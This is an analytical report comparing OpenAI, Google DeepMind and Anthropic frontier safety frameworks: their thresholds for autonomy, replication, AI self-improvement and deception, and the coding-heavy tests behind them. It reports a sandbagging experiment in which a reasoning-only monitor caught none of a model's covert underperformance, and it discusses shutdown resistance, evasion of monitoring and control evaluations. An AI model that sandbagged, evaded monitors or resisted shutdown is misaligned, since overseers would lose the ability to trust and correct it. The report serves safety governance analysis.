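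Neither threshold mentions code. A research engineer programs for much of the day, so a model could get much of the way to High through programming alone. But High is defined by a model's effect in the world rather than a test score, so a model that mostly suggested better experiments could also reach it if researchers gained as much. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz points out that a model can be as useful as an assistant without being able to do the assistant's whole job. He would have preferred a percentage, and guesses that one strong assistant speeds up a researcher's work by 50% to 100%.

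He also questions the baseline. He thinks the models of April 2025 would already have been very close to High if measured against 2021. AI Lab Watch was less worried about where OpenAI had drawn this line and thought models below it were not frightening in terms of self-improvement.

At the High threshold, OpenAI requires only security controls, with no specific protections against misalignment. AI Lab Watch tentatively wished that using such a model inside the company would trigger those protections, and Mowshowitz found it strange that internal use was exempt. At the Critical threshold, OpenAI promises to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

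Mowshowitz's most serious complaint about the thresholds is that the lagging indicator would come "way too late". If "several months" means three and each generation takes four weeks, OpenAI would have built three new generations before the acceleration had lasted long enough to count. Those generations would have taken more than a year at the 2024 pace. Mowshowitz expects at least four generations, because each new model would help build the next.

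He adds that, from what he has heard, the lagging indicator is only a secondary backstop. That helps if the leading indicator gives earlier warning, but the leading indicator requires a "superhuman" model, which is a very high bar. Under the 2023 wording, a model that did AI research fully autonomously was Critical whether or not it was better than people. Under the new wording, a model that matched an ordinary scientist but ran in thousands of copies might not count as superhuman. OpenAI would then have to wait for the lagging indicator, even though the copies could already be doing most of its research.

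The framework calls for extreme caution with models that have reached Critical and those that OpenAI forecasts will reach it. How much this helps depends on whether OpenAI makes such forecasts and acts on them. The gap between High and Critical is still wide. If AI tripled the pace of progress, a generation would take about seven weeks instead of 20, and the lagging indicator would still not apply. Anthropic's acceleration condition, which measures progress differently, requires only a doubling.

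### Autonomy and replication without thresholds

Long-range Autonomy is the ability to carry out, without human direction, a long sequence of actions that causes one of the High-level dangers, such as a cyberattack. OpenAI's definition includes "successful social engineering attacks when needed". This broad definition combines technical work and dealing with people more clearly than the 2023 scale did.

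It also preserves persuasion, which OpenAI otherwise removed from version 2 of the framework, saying that it did not fit the criteria and that many of the problems needed a response from society. AI Lab Watch agreed with the removal. Mowshowitz disagreed, arguing that persuasion could be irremediable in practice because people who had been won over would not want to undo the harm.

OpenAI attached few requirements to Long-range Autonomy. Its "potential response" is to write a report on safeguards against misalignment if the model also has a High or Critical capability in a Tracked Category. An extremely autonomous model without such a capability would not need a report. Separately, OpenAI requires protections against misalignment before it uses a model with High cybersecurity capability on a large scale internally. AI Lab Watch could not tell whether that requirement also depended on Long-range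 Autonomy, or when OpenAI would measure it. OpenAI promises to publish test results only for the Tracked Categories.

The results of autonomy tests can also reduce the safeguards a model needs. When OpenAI has to show that a misaligned model could not cause severe harm, it may rely on one or more arguments, such as that people and monitoring software would catch harmful actions, or that the model lacks the permissions to carry them out. It can also argue that the model lacks autonomous capability, using Long-range Autonomy tests as evidence. If those tests consisted mainly of programming tasks, a model that was bad at programming but good at manipulating staff might look safe enough to do without the other protections.

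OpenAI's version of ARA also requires the system to resist shutdown and to commit illegal acts that together cause severe harm, whether on instruction or on its own initiative. The definition adds that this happens "without also utilizing capabilities tracked in other Tracked Categories". Taken literally, this describes a system that causes harm without hacking, building weapons or improving itself. The fifty thousand fraudulent copies of the holiday-flat agent could fit the definition if they also kept themselves running, resisted shutdown and did enough damage. Mowshowitz at first read the phrase as excluding replication that relied on tracked abilities, but says he was assured that OpenAI did not mean this. On either reading, the definition does not require programming skill.

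OpenAI lists only one response for replication, which is to make it a Tracked Category. A developer that discovered this ability in a model would then have to write the thresholds and choose the safeguards after the model had already been built.

### Did the criteria justify the demotion?

Mowshowitz agreed that OpenAI should treat long-range autonomy and replication as distinct threats, but he strongly disliked their demotion and thought they were clearly not too immature to track. He argued that autonomy was emerging rapidly and that a report published that week on RepliBench, a new benchmark for autonomous replication, showed that models were close to being able to replicate on their own. If OpenAI could not measure a danger, he argued, it should make a qualitative judgement and treat a suspected High capability as High.

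He also proposed rating a model Critical, as in 2023, if it could survive profitably and replicate with minimal instruction, and High if it could do so when someone explained the methods in detail. This would have added the intermediate level that the 2023 scale lacked.

OpenAI did not say which of its five criteria replication failed. It seems unlikely to have failed on plausibility, because the company had a causal path in mind in 2023, when it wrote that a surviving model would be very difficult to control and might adapt to attempts to shut it down. The same passage suggests that the harm could be irremediable. The risk also looks net new, because no software available in 2021 could earn enough money to sustain itself and spread without human help.

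Severity and measurability are harder to establish. A self-sustaining system that steals modest sums would fall far short of OpenAI's standard for severe harm, which is hundreds of billions of dollars in damage or thousands of casualties. OpenAI avoids part of this question by including severe harm in its definition of replication, but it still needs to explain how a system would do that much damage without using a tracked ability. RepliBench is evidence that people can test some components of replication, but it does not show that a high score corresponds closely to the potential for severe harm, which the criterion requires.

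On these two points, OpenAI had a reasonable case for further research but a weaker one for having no threshold in the meantime, because it could have kept the 2023 wording provisionally. Mowshowitz argues more broadly that defending only against dangers one can describe in detail is doomed to fail. This is an objection to the criteria themselves, and a developer that accepted it would have to track some risks it cannot yet measure.

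Long-range autonomy is different because a model that can work alone for weeks does no harm just by doing so. It becomes dangerous when it can also do something like break into a power company. OpenAI describes some Research Categories as abilities that may cause no direct risk but could undermine the safeguards against other risks. It would make sense to decide how strict those other safeguards should be based on whether a model has such an ability, if OpenAI made the adjustment compulsory instead of "potential".

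But self-improvement also does most of its harm indirectly, since faster research hurts no one until it moves too fast for people to oversee. If OpenAI includes self-improvement anyway, indirect harm can't be the reason it leaves out long-range autonomy.

The availability of tests explains the difference better. OpenAI's announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), describes Tracked Categories as established areas where the company has mature evaluations and safeguards. Even a serious danger can therefore lack a threshold because nobody has built a good test for it. OpenAI promised to work on those tests but set no date for finishing them.

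### Loss of control, with software as the example

Autonomy returned to OpenAI's published policies in 2026, partly because of new laws. On 28 May OpenAI (2026) announced a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how it complies with California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models. The Preparedness Framework remained the foundation for how OpenAI manages the most serious risks. The new document covers much smaller disasters, including any single incident in which a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage or losses.

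One of its four risks is loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. This includes cases where a model evades its developer's controls, or does something on its own that would count as murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. OpenAI divides the risk into three tiers.

| Tier | Ability to work alone | Ability to deceive | OpenAI's examples |
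|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reliably completes complex tasks with many steps, but below expert level | Deceives only in narrow situations with heavy prompting | Well-defined coding tasks; subtly underperforming on a test when told to |
| 2 | Has roughly the impact of a human expert on complex, sustained tasks | Reliably evades many kinds of detection, including monitoring of its written reasoning | Complete, complex software projects; hidden flaws that survive expert review; exploiting gaps in monitoring |
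| 3 | Surpasses the best human experts on most complex projects and works alone for long periods | Monitoring cannot reliably detect or rule out evasion | Diverse, open-ended projects; acquiring resources against active countermeasures |

The tier descriptions do not mention programming. A model that managed a company's purchasing for a year and hid its mistakes from the auditors could satisfy the description of Tier 2. But the examples of competent work at Tiers 1 and 2 both involve software. Anyone designing a test has to decide what "complex, sustained tasks" means, and these examples suggest coding tasks.

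In the 2023 scale, resource acquisition was half of one route to Medium. It now appears only among the examples for the top tier, and in a harder form. The intermediate stage is still about engineering, so the first two tiers offer little guidance to someone who wants early warning of a model learning to support itself.

Joining autonomy to deception creates a different problem. The holiday-flat agent doesn't need to evade monitoring, because its owner has stopped checking. A much more powerful agent in the same position might cause serious losses without being especially good at concealment, so it would not clearly reach Tier 2. The Tier 2 description would suit a closely watched model in an AI company better than a neglected one elsewhere.

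OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory, except those for self-improvement risks. The tier tables do not assign a particular safeguard to each level, and OpenAI says it adapts its measures to the model's capability and deployment. It also brought back manipulation as a legal risk category but gave it no tiers, because it thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

### The unfinished rewrite

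In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, the company said its models were approaching or crossing thresholds first set out in the document, much of which dated from 2023. The announcement followed a breach of Hugging Face's systems by an unreleased OpenAI model, but OpenAI said it was tightening its standards more broadly. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) also reported that OpenAI was preparing another version.

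OpenAI appears not to have published that version by the end of November 2026. When it rated Astra Critical in cybersecurity on 1 September, it linked to the April 2025 framework, in which it had written that it expected to update the document before any of its models reached Critical. On 5 November it gave another model the same rating, as CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reported, so the old levels were still in use.

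In September, OpenAI's public position on recursive self-improvement (RSI) was that "fully autonomous RSI is not happening today". Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* quotes this from a company blog post, which added that OpenAI should not pursue it until it could do so safely. Version 2 defines the Critical threshold as fully automated AI research, so the statement implies that OpenAI did not think any model had reached it, though it doesn't indicate how close the models were.

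Two posts in November described changes to safeguards and proposals for the industry, but neither appears to alter an autonomy threshold. On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out protections for research, use inside the company and release to the public. According to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, OpenAI now trains its frontier models without access to the live internet and asks for stronger evidence throughout training that they behave as intended. It has also built a "Control Room" that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

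These measures depend heavily on what a model can access. During research, OpenAI relies on isolating the model. Once employees use it internally, they can connect it to the wider internet and to the company's messages, code and infrastructure. OpenAI then relies more on the model's alignment and on live monitoring. These measures address some of the dangers of long-range autonomy without a threshold for it, and they would apply to a model that manipulated employees as well as to one that wrote malicious code.

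OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, posted on 30 November, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants the first shared threshold to focus on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. Developers would compare models using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, and other evaluations. The proposal builds on a 22 November essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who asked developers to agree on which monitoring improvements they would need before crossing each threshold.

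A threshold that used perplexity would not depend mainly on programming, since perplexity can be measured on any kind of text. But perplexity does not measure what a model has access to, so the judgement about how well people can monitor the model would have to consider its access.

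## What replaced Google DeepMind's autonomy level?

In February 2025, Google DeepMind removed its autonomy level, which had described a model that acquires resources and keeps copies of itself running. Anthropic had dropped its replication threshold four months earlier, and OpenAI made a similar change two months later. Google DeepMind said that new levels for deceptive models covered most of the danger. But those levels measure whether a model could evade oversight, and a model that supported itself without hiding might never reach them.

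### The level of May 2024

Version 1.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* set thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, in four initial domains: autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine learning R&D. The company identified the main ways a model could cause harm and defined each level as the smallest set of abilities a model would need to do so.

Autonomy level 1 applied to a model that could expand its "effective capacity in the world" by obtaining resources without human help and spending them on rented computers that keep further copies of it running. A model could reach the Medium level on OpenAI's scale at the time through coding alone, but it could not reach Google DeepMind's level that way. Google DeepMind described the autonomy domain as covering agency and flexible use of tools over long periods and across many fields. When Google DeepMind (2024) announced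 the framework, "exceptional agency" was its first example of a capability that could lead to severe risks.

The company argued that such a model could do harm in many ways, could expand its activities without running short of resources, and would be especially hard to constrain if well-equipped criminals supported it. Google DeepMind therefore classed autonomy as a misuse risk, in which a person uses the model to do harm, and left systems that act against people on their own to a later version of its framework.

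Google DeepMind also set two levels for AI research alongside this level. A model would reach Machine Learning R&D level 1 if it could significantly accelerate research at a leading lab, for example by tripling the pace of algorithmic progress. It would reach level 2 if it could automate the whole research process at a fraction of the cost of human labour. Google DeepMind thought this might enable "hyperbolic growth" in AI capabilities, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before.

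Autonomy level 1 never had safeguards of its own, because the company had not yet decided which safeguards each level required. It described five grades of security and four grades of protection for released models, but postponed matching them to the levels. It did promise to halt development or deployment, or take other steps such as running more precise tests, if a model passed its early warning tests before suitable safeguards were ready.

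### Why the company removed it

Google DeepMind explained the removal of the autonomy domain in a footnote to version 2.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025). The announcement, *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), describes the new approach to deception at some length but does not mention the removal.

The footnote gives two reasons. The first is that the framework's section on misalignment now covered "most of the advanced risk". The second concerns misuse. According to the company's threat models, a released model with this ability would need no extra safeguards, and security at about level 2 would protect its weights well enough. (The levels come from the research organisation RAND, whose scale for protecting model weights runs from 1 to 5.)

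The point about security cannot justify the removal by itself, because in the same document Google DeepMind recommended level 2 for models that could help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, yet kept both thresholds. So the argument about misuse depends on the claim that a released model would need no extra safeguards. Google DeepMind did not publish the threat models behind this claim, which is surprising because nine months earlier it had called the risks large and hard to predict.

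Anthropic had given a similar reason in October 2024, when it decided that replication did not require its ASL-3 protections. But Anthropic was writing about early signs of the ability, while Google DeepMind's level described a model that could already pay its own running costs and make copies of itself. Google DeepMind's claim was therefore much stronger and needed more support than a footnote.

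### Stealth in place of survival

Version 2.0 defined deceptive alignment as the risk that AI systems deliberately undermine human control. Google DeepMind set two levels for this risk, both based on instrumental reasoning, roughly the ability to work out what steps would help achieve a goal.

A model reaches Instrumental Reasoning Level 1 if it has enough situational awareness and stealth that Google DeepMind cannot rule out that it could significantly undermine human control. Situational awareness is the ability to work out and use relevant details of the setting in which the model runs, and stealth is the ability to get around basic oversight. The company responded to this level with an automated monitor that reads the model's written reasoning for signs of scheming.

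Google DeepMind would first try to argue that a model lacked the ability to undermine control. If it couldn't, it would argue that the monitor would catch the model, and support this with a control evaluation, which tests whether the safeguards hold even if the model is trying to defeat them. A model reaches Level 2 when neither argument works. The company had no safeguard to offer for Level 2 and described the problem as future work.

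These levels cover only part of what Autonomy level 1 covered. They concern whether a model could evade its overseers, whereas the old level concerned whether it could sustain itself. If a Gemini model had to escape from Google before it could do harm, a test for stealth might give earlier warning than a test of whether the model could sustain itself. But a criminal who steals a model's weights and puts it to work doesn't want to stop it, so the model has no need to deceive him. Autonomy level 1 was written for this kind of misuse, and version 2.0 did not replace it with another level.

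The replacement became weaker seven months later. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) described its section on misalignment as "illustrative only". It kept both instrumental reasoning levels but set no security requirements for them and no criteria for deciding whether the risk was acceptable. It now said only that the monitor "may be applied". Version 2.0 had already called its approach exploratory, but it had also relied on that approach as a reason for removing the autonomy level.

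Version 3.0 also extended Google DeepMind's safety reviews to large-scale internal use of models that can accelerate AI research. In *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) explain that such models might act in ways nobody directed, and that developers would probably build them into their own work. The extended reviews address misalignment, but only in models that have reached one of the research levels.

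Version 3.0 also added an exploratory level for harmful manipulation, five months after OpenAI removed persuasion from its own framework. A model reaches this level if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in "identified high stakes contexts", with severe harm as the likely result. An agent supporting itself would need some ability to influence people, but it could manage with far less than this level requires. Google DeepMind treats manipulation as a form of misuse and does not connect it with a model's ability to support itself. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), published that November, does not include autonomy in its list of the risk domains then in force.

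### The tracked level of April 2026

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) introduced Tracked Capability Levels for abilities that could lead to significant but not severe harm. One of them, the Stealth and Situational Awareness level, is defined almost word for word like the old Instrumental Reasoning Level 1, but reaching it now has consequences.

When a model reaches this level, Google DeepMind promises to assess periodically how much misalignment risk remains. The assessments cover "high-risk internal deployments", such as using the model to build the company's security systems or to automate AI research. Version 3.0 singled out large-scale internal use. The new wording depends on what employees use the model for, so it could cover a small project with access to something sensitive.

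If the company finds the risk from internal use unacceptable, it will add safeguards, such as monitoring the model's reasoning. It can also accept the risk without safeguards if it judges that the model is very unlikely to have the tendencies that would make it dangerous. This exception is reasonable because a model that can deceive people may not tend to do so. But that judgement depends on evidence about the model's behaviour, which a model with enough stealth and situational awareness may be able to distort.

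Google DeepMind does not recommend a particular level of security for a model that reaches the tracked level. It requires a safety case, a structured argument that severe risks are acceptably low, at the critical levels but not at the tracked level. The ability that versions 2.0 and 3.0 listed under "critical" is now in the lower tier, though the process attached to it is firmer than in version 3.0.

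Instrumental Reasoning Level 2 has no successor. When Google DeepMind assesses the remaining risk from a model, it still considers whether the model could get around safeguards, so it might notice that monitoring had stopped working, but no level defines that point in advance. The next levels up in this part of the framework are about AI research, and a model could become very good at hiding its reasoning without speeding up research.

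### From "could accelerate" to "has been used"

Google DeepMind reworded its two research levels in version 2.0 and again in version 3.0. Version 3.1 left them unchanged.

| Version | Speeding up AI research | Automating AI research |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | Could significantly accelerate research at a leading lab, for example by tripling the pace of algorithmic progress | Could automate the whole process at a fraction of human labour costs |
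| 2.0 | Can speed up AI development, or has done so, making progress substantially faster (for example, twice as fast) than in 2020–2024 | Can automate the whole process at a cost competitive with people who use AI tools |
| 3.0 and 3.1 | Has sped up AI development, making progress substantially faster than "historical rates" | Can do all the work of "any team of researchers at Google" that improves AI capabilities, at about the same total cost |

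The example in the first level fell from three times the normal rate of progress in version 1.0 to twice the normal rate in version 2.0. This did not necessarily make the level easier to reach, because version 1.0 counted only algorithmic progress, while version 2.0 counted AI progress as a whole. In Anthropic's illustration, algorithms improve threefold in a normal year and computing power also triples, so total growth is ninefold. If algorithms improved at three times their normal pace, they would bring 27-fold growth (3 × 3 × 3) in a year, and the usual tripling of computing power would raise the total to 81-fold. That equals two normal years of growth (9 × 9), which matches the example in version 2.0.

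The removal of "can" in version 3.0 matters more, because under version 2.0 a model could reach the level before anyone had used it for research. Now the level applies only if a model "has been used to accelerate AI development" and AI progress has become substantially faster as a result. This makes it an outcome measure, triggered by an effect in the world instead of a test score. As with OpenAI's High threshold, a model can reach the level without being good at programming.

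As with OpenAI's lagging indicator, the warning comes late, when people may already have been using the model without the security the level calls for. Google DeepMind therefore sets an alert threshold slightly below each critical level. Crossing it is meant to show that a model might reach the critical level before the next full assessment, and prompts a closer analysis and a response plan.

Google DeepMind no longer gives a figure for how much progress must speed up, though OpenAI and Anthropic both do. It has also dropped the 2020–2024 baseline. If "historical rates" come to include years in which AI was already helping researchers, the baseline will rise and the level will become harder to reach. Anthropic avoids this by comparing progress with a period in which AI gave no significant help. Google DeepMind also doesn't say whether it means its own progress or the whole field's.

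Google DeepMind says it may use evidence of its own progress, alongside tests of a model's research ability, to decide whether a model is at or near either research level. It reasons that its tests for most dangers have to be cautious because outsiders might put far more effort into drawing out a model's abilities than the company put into assessing them. But it does not expect anyone to put significantly more effort into AI research than Google does, so Google should be among the first to see if a model could greatly accelerate that research.

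This is a good argument for looking at real work and not test scores alone. But the evidence will be inside the company, where it is hard for others to check. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary published on Substack, mostly welcomes the update, especially the tracked levels and the tighter security. It criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement with little outside accountability, and finds the new governance section thin. That section is a single paragraph. Version 2.0 named three Google councils that might review and approve a response plan, but version 3.1 refers only to "the appropriate governance function".

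The automation level still describes what a model can do, whether or not Google has used it that way. "Any team" presumably means that a model must be able to replace every team, but it could also mean at least one. The difference is large, because some teams do much more routine engineering than others. On the stricter reading, the level resembles Anthropic's staff-replacement condition, except that Anthropic allows the models to cost more.

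### The safeguards for the research levels

Google DeepMind recommends security level 3 for a model that has accelerated research, which includes measures to prevent any one person from accessing the weights on their own. It does not recommend a higher level because it expects acceleration to come from whole systems of models built into researchers' working routines, so a thief who took only the weights would get less of the benefit. For a model that can automate research, it recommends level 4, which isolates the weights further and strengthens the security of data centres. It stresses that level 4 would work only if the whole field adopted it.

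These are recommendations, and Google DeepMind may accept weaker security if other developers apply the same level to similar models, or if it decides that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks.

For both research levels, the company must also show that it has reduced the risk from use of the model to an acceptable level. Safeguards can include monitoring, auditing, training the model to behave as intended, and limiting its affordances. An internal body must approve the safety case before any outside release or high-risk internal use. Further development does not require that approval but must still meet the security conditions.

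### What remains of resource acquisition

In every version of the framework, Google DeepMind has said that risk assessment will involve "cross-cutting capabilities" such as agency and tool use. An agent would need these abilities to rent a server, open an account or run a business through online services. Google DeepMind has not set a level for either since it removed Autonomy level 1. They count only insofar as they help a model reach a level defined by another capability.

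The fifty thousand copies of the holiday-flat agent that rent out imaginary flats would probably not reach any of the current levels. They do no AI research and need no advanced hacking. They deceive tenants, but the manipulation level was not designed for such ordinary deception. If the criminal running them has the weights on his own computers, they also don't have to evade Google's oversight. A more capable version might reach the cyber level by breaking into banks, but that level would cover its hacking, not its ability to sustain itself.

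A level for models that can acquire resources and sustain themselves would fit well among Google DeepMind's tracked levels, which exist for harm that is significant but not severe. The objection that fraud of this kind is not severe enough for a critical level is therefore weaker now than it was in 2025. Google DeepMind has said that it may add tracked levels for other risks as its threat modelling develops.

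Google DeepMind does not appear to have released a version of its framework after 3.1, the newest on its own list. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) still assesses the company's latest model against critical and tracked levels. Mowshowitz notes in *Gemini 4 Argon* that the company, in its summary, "cannot rule out various thresholds", so the exact wording of the levels is beginning to matter in practice.

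In the framework, access is mainly something to restrict once a model has reached a level. Google DeepMind lists limits on affordances among the safeguards for its stealth and research levels, but not for misuse. A cap on the holiday-flat agent's spending is this sort of safeguard, but the framework would call for it only if the underlying model were also good at evading oversight or at AI research.

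## How much of the testing behind the thresholds is programming?

Nearly every formal test that OpenAI and Anthropic have used for these thresholds requires a model to write or run code. The tests have shifted from repairing ordinary software towards machine learning experiments. The newest models pass many of the tests, and the companies now rely more on their staff's judgement and on estimates of how much of their research AI already does. They publish the results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models.

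### The early tests

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card*, published in August 2024, covers the tests for the single autonomy scale in force at the time. Fear of replication motivated the most ambitious tasks. In one, GPT-4o had to build a relay through which other people could use OpenAI's service, which is simple engineering but would help a fraudster. In another, it was given a cloud account and told to run an open-source language model there. GPT-4o completed none of these tasks in 100 attempts, though it managed some of the steps.

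OpenAI also tested GPT-4o on SWE-bench, a set of real bugs in open-source software that a model must fix so that the project's own tests pass. It fixed 19% of them, and it failed all ten attempts at a set of machine learning tasks from METR. Given 100 tries at each coding question from OpenAI's job interviews, it found a correct answer to 95% of them. It scored 61% on the interviews' multiple-choice questions. OpenAI rated its autonomy Low.

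Every test except the multiple-choice one required programming or server work. The replication tasks came closest to testing broader agent abilities, but OpenAI supplied the account, so GPT-4o never had to pay for anything or convince anyone that it was a legitimate customer.

Anthropic's February 2025 system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet describes how the company tested for its software engineering checkpoint. Anthropic used 42 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a version of SWE-bench that people had screened for fairness. It chose problems that the screeners thought would take an engineer more than an hour. A model had to solve half of them to pass. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 23% on average, and Claude Opus 4, released that May, averaged 16.6 of the 42, or about 40%.

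Anthropic also gave Opus 4 research tasks. One was to speed up the training of a small language model, and Opus 4 achieved about a threefold speedup, short of the fourfold pass mark. Anthropic also asked four of its researchers whether the model could do all of a junior colleague's work, and all four said no. None of this evidence covered earning money, opening accounts or dealing with people.

The omission became more noticeable as the models improved at other things. Later in 2025, in the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic named software engineering and "tool and computer use" as the model's strongest areas, but its checkpoint covered only software engineering.

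### Why the coding tests stopped helping

A test saturates when models score so highly that the scores no longer show which model is stronger. Once models pass a checkpoint, the developer also loses its easiest argument for safety.

SWE-bench Verified also proved unreliable. In February 2026 OpenAI audited 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, the ones that models often failed. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, at least 59.4% of those 138 (about 82 problems, or one in six of all 500) had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training.

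Remembering answers raises a model's score, while faulty tests that reject correct repairs lower it. A developer who bases a safety decision on the hardest problems is especially at risk of mistaking a faulty test for a missing ability, because OpenAI found the faulty tests among the problems that models often failed.

Private tests have had similar problems. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains why the company replaced its older tests for AI self-improvement. Models were saturating Monorepo-Bench, an internal software engineering test in which they make requested changes to code. Another test, OPQA, contained problems that were impossible to solve under the test conditions, so the overall results were hard to interpret.

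The same card shows how memory can inflate a score. In ExploitBench, a model is given a known flaw in a web browser's JavaScript engine and has to turn it into a working attack. Astra scored 100% even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried. In one case it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and instead exploited a different published flaw from memory.

By the spring of 2026, Claude Mythos Preview had saturated many of Anthropic's concrete tests, according to *Section 2*, an online summary of the model's system card. The summary reports that Anthropic's conclusion about catastrophic risk therefore involved judgement calls.

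### The five tests behind OpenAI's decision

OpenAI decided in September 2026 that Astra was below its High threshold for AI self-improvement, citing five tests it had introduced with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Test | What the model has to do | Main ability tested |
|---|---|---|
| Internal Research Debugging | Find and fix 41 real bugs in OpenAI's research experiments | Research |
| KernelGen 1P | Write fast, low-level programs for OpenAI's own chips | Coding |
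| NanoGPT | Make a small language model train faster on one processor | Research |
| PostTrainBench Lite | Improve an existing open-source model within five hours | Research |
| MLE-Bench Revised | Solve 72 problems of the kind set in machine learning competitions | Research |

By this sorting, one of the five tests is mainly coding and the other four are mainly research. None measures wider agent ability, staff opinion or the pace of AI progress. The sorting is debatable, since debugging an experiment is partly programming. A model does all five tests by writing and running code, so one that could not program would fail them all, however good its scientific ideas were.

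A good programmer would not necessarily pass. In PostTrainBench Lite, for instance, the model has to choose training data, pick a method and use early results to decide what to try next. OpenAI measures how much of the distance it covers between the untrained base model and a reference version that has already been through this kind of training:

score = (model's result − base result) ÷ (reference result − base result)

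If the base model gets 20% on a benchmark, the reference version gets 60% and Astra's version gets 50%, Astra scores 0.75, because its version gained 30 points and the reference version gained 40. OpenAI caps the score at 1, so a model that only matched the reference version would get the same score as one that did far better, even though detecting the second model matters most for a self-improvement threshold.

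NanoGPT leaves more room for improvement. Its score is the percentage by which the model cuts the original training time. The best human solution scores 72.38%, which makes training about 3.6 times as fast. Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI cautions that success with a small training setup does not show that a model could design and run training at the largest scale.

The debugging test comes closest to the daily work of OpenAI's researchers. The bugs had taken experienced staff hours or days to fix. The evaluation also includes six tasks that require the model to rediscover misbehaviour or faulty training environments without being told what to look for. Astra scored 78.05%, which corresponds to 32 of 41. OpenAI says this is below its indicative threshold for High.

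OpenAI does not state that threshold in writing, but it must lie between 33 bugs and all 41. That is a small margin on a small test, since each bug is worth about 2.4 percentage points. The comparison with people is also harsher than it looks. Although OpenAI's researchers eventually solved every bug, it may be that no single engineer could have solved them all, and one who fixed 32 would probably be a valued colleague.

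OpenAI defines High by how much a model helps its researchers, but none of the five tests measures how much faster they work with Astra. OpenAI may still be right that Astra falls short of High, but the tests support that conclusion only indirectly.

OpenAI tested hacking far more ambitiously. Its experts gave Astra a goal, web access and up to 64 subordinate agents, and did not let themselves contribute any ideas. Astra found previously unknown flaws in a widely used browser and had a working attack after 29 hours. When the experts noticed that the version it had attacked lacked some protections, they asked for an attack on the official release, and Astra produced one in another 12 hours.

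None of the published tests for self-improvement comes close to giving a model an open research question and a large computing budget, then letting it work alone for a week. PostTrainBench Lite even cuts the original test's time limit from ten hours to five. OpenAI acknowledges that all its results are lower bounds, because longer runs or better tools could bring out abilities that its tests missed.

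Astra's card includes broader agent tests, but they measure what the model tends to do. OpenAI tested whether Astra would make unauthorised transactions, destroy data or get around controls in realistic browsing and office settings, and found that it did so much less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. The results show little about how much Astra could do if it tried, and OpenAI does not list them as evidence for any capability threshold.

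One Anthropic test comes closer. In July 2026, Anthropic tested whether a version of Claude Opus 5 trained to be helpful without the usual refusals could run an influence campaign on its own, and found that it fell well short of the ability needed. Running such a campaign presumably takes planning and persuasion as well as technical skill. Anthropic reports the result under agent safety, separately from automated research.

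### Could a model fail on purpose?

A low score is evidence that a model lacks an ability only if the model tried. Deliberate underperformance, known as sandbagging, would make the results of both coding and research tests unreliable. OpenAI investigated sandbagging with Monorepo-Bench, a test it had stopped using for the threshold.

When OpenAI told Astra to underperform and hide it, a monitor that read only the model's written reasoning caught none of the sandbagging on Monorepo-Bench. The first layer of OpenAI's production monitoring, which also had access to the model's actions, flagged 2.1% of it. OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

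The experiment shows what Astra can do when instructed. It gives no reason to think the model held back on the five self-improvement tests, and Astra did not hide the sandbagging when OpenAI told it only that its reasoning was being observed. But a developer that relies on failed tests now needs separate evidence that its model honestly tried to pass them.

### Comparison and judgement at Anthropic

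By February 2026 Anthropic was struggling to rule out with tests alone that its models had reached its AI R&D-4 threshold. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, it reported asking 16 employees whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher if its tools were improved for three months, and none thought it could. Staff who use a model every day notice weaknesses that a five-hour task cannot reveal, such as losing track of an experiment's purpose. But they work for the company that would have to pay for the safeguards, and 16 is a small sample.

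In April, Anthropic relied more heavily on employees' experience to assess Claude Mythos Preview. Its main argument was that they had used the model extensively and that it did not seem close to replacing research scientists and engineers, especially senior ones.

Anthropic added a measurement based on a capability index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number. Suppose a developer's best model gains 15 points a year for three years and then 30 points in the fourth. The slope of the line through the scores has doubled, which might mean that AI has begun to speed up its own development, that the developer bought more chips, or that its researchers made more progress than usual. Anthropic found that its line had steepened, but attributed the gains it could identify to people.

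The slope of an index depends less on any single test, so one saturated benchmark matters less. Programming still counts whenever the index includes coding benchmarks. The company also has to decide who or what deserves credit for the progress, which is the hardest step. Outsiders can check the scores of released models, but they cannot easily check who had the ideas behind the progress.

For its next models, Anthropic used a simpler argument, comparing each with another of its own models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, published in May, concludes that the model did not advance the frontier beyond the company's most capable existing model. In June, Anthropic (2026) placed Claude Sonnet 5 below the automated research threshold because it was less capable than Claude Mythos 5 on every automated evaluation.

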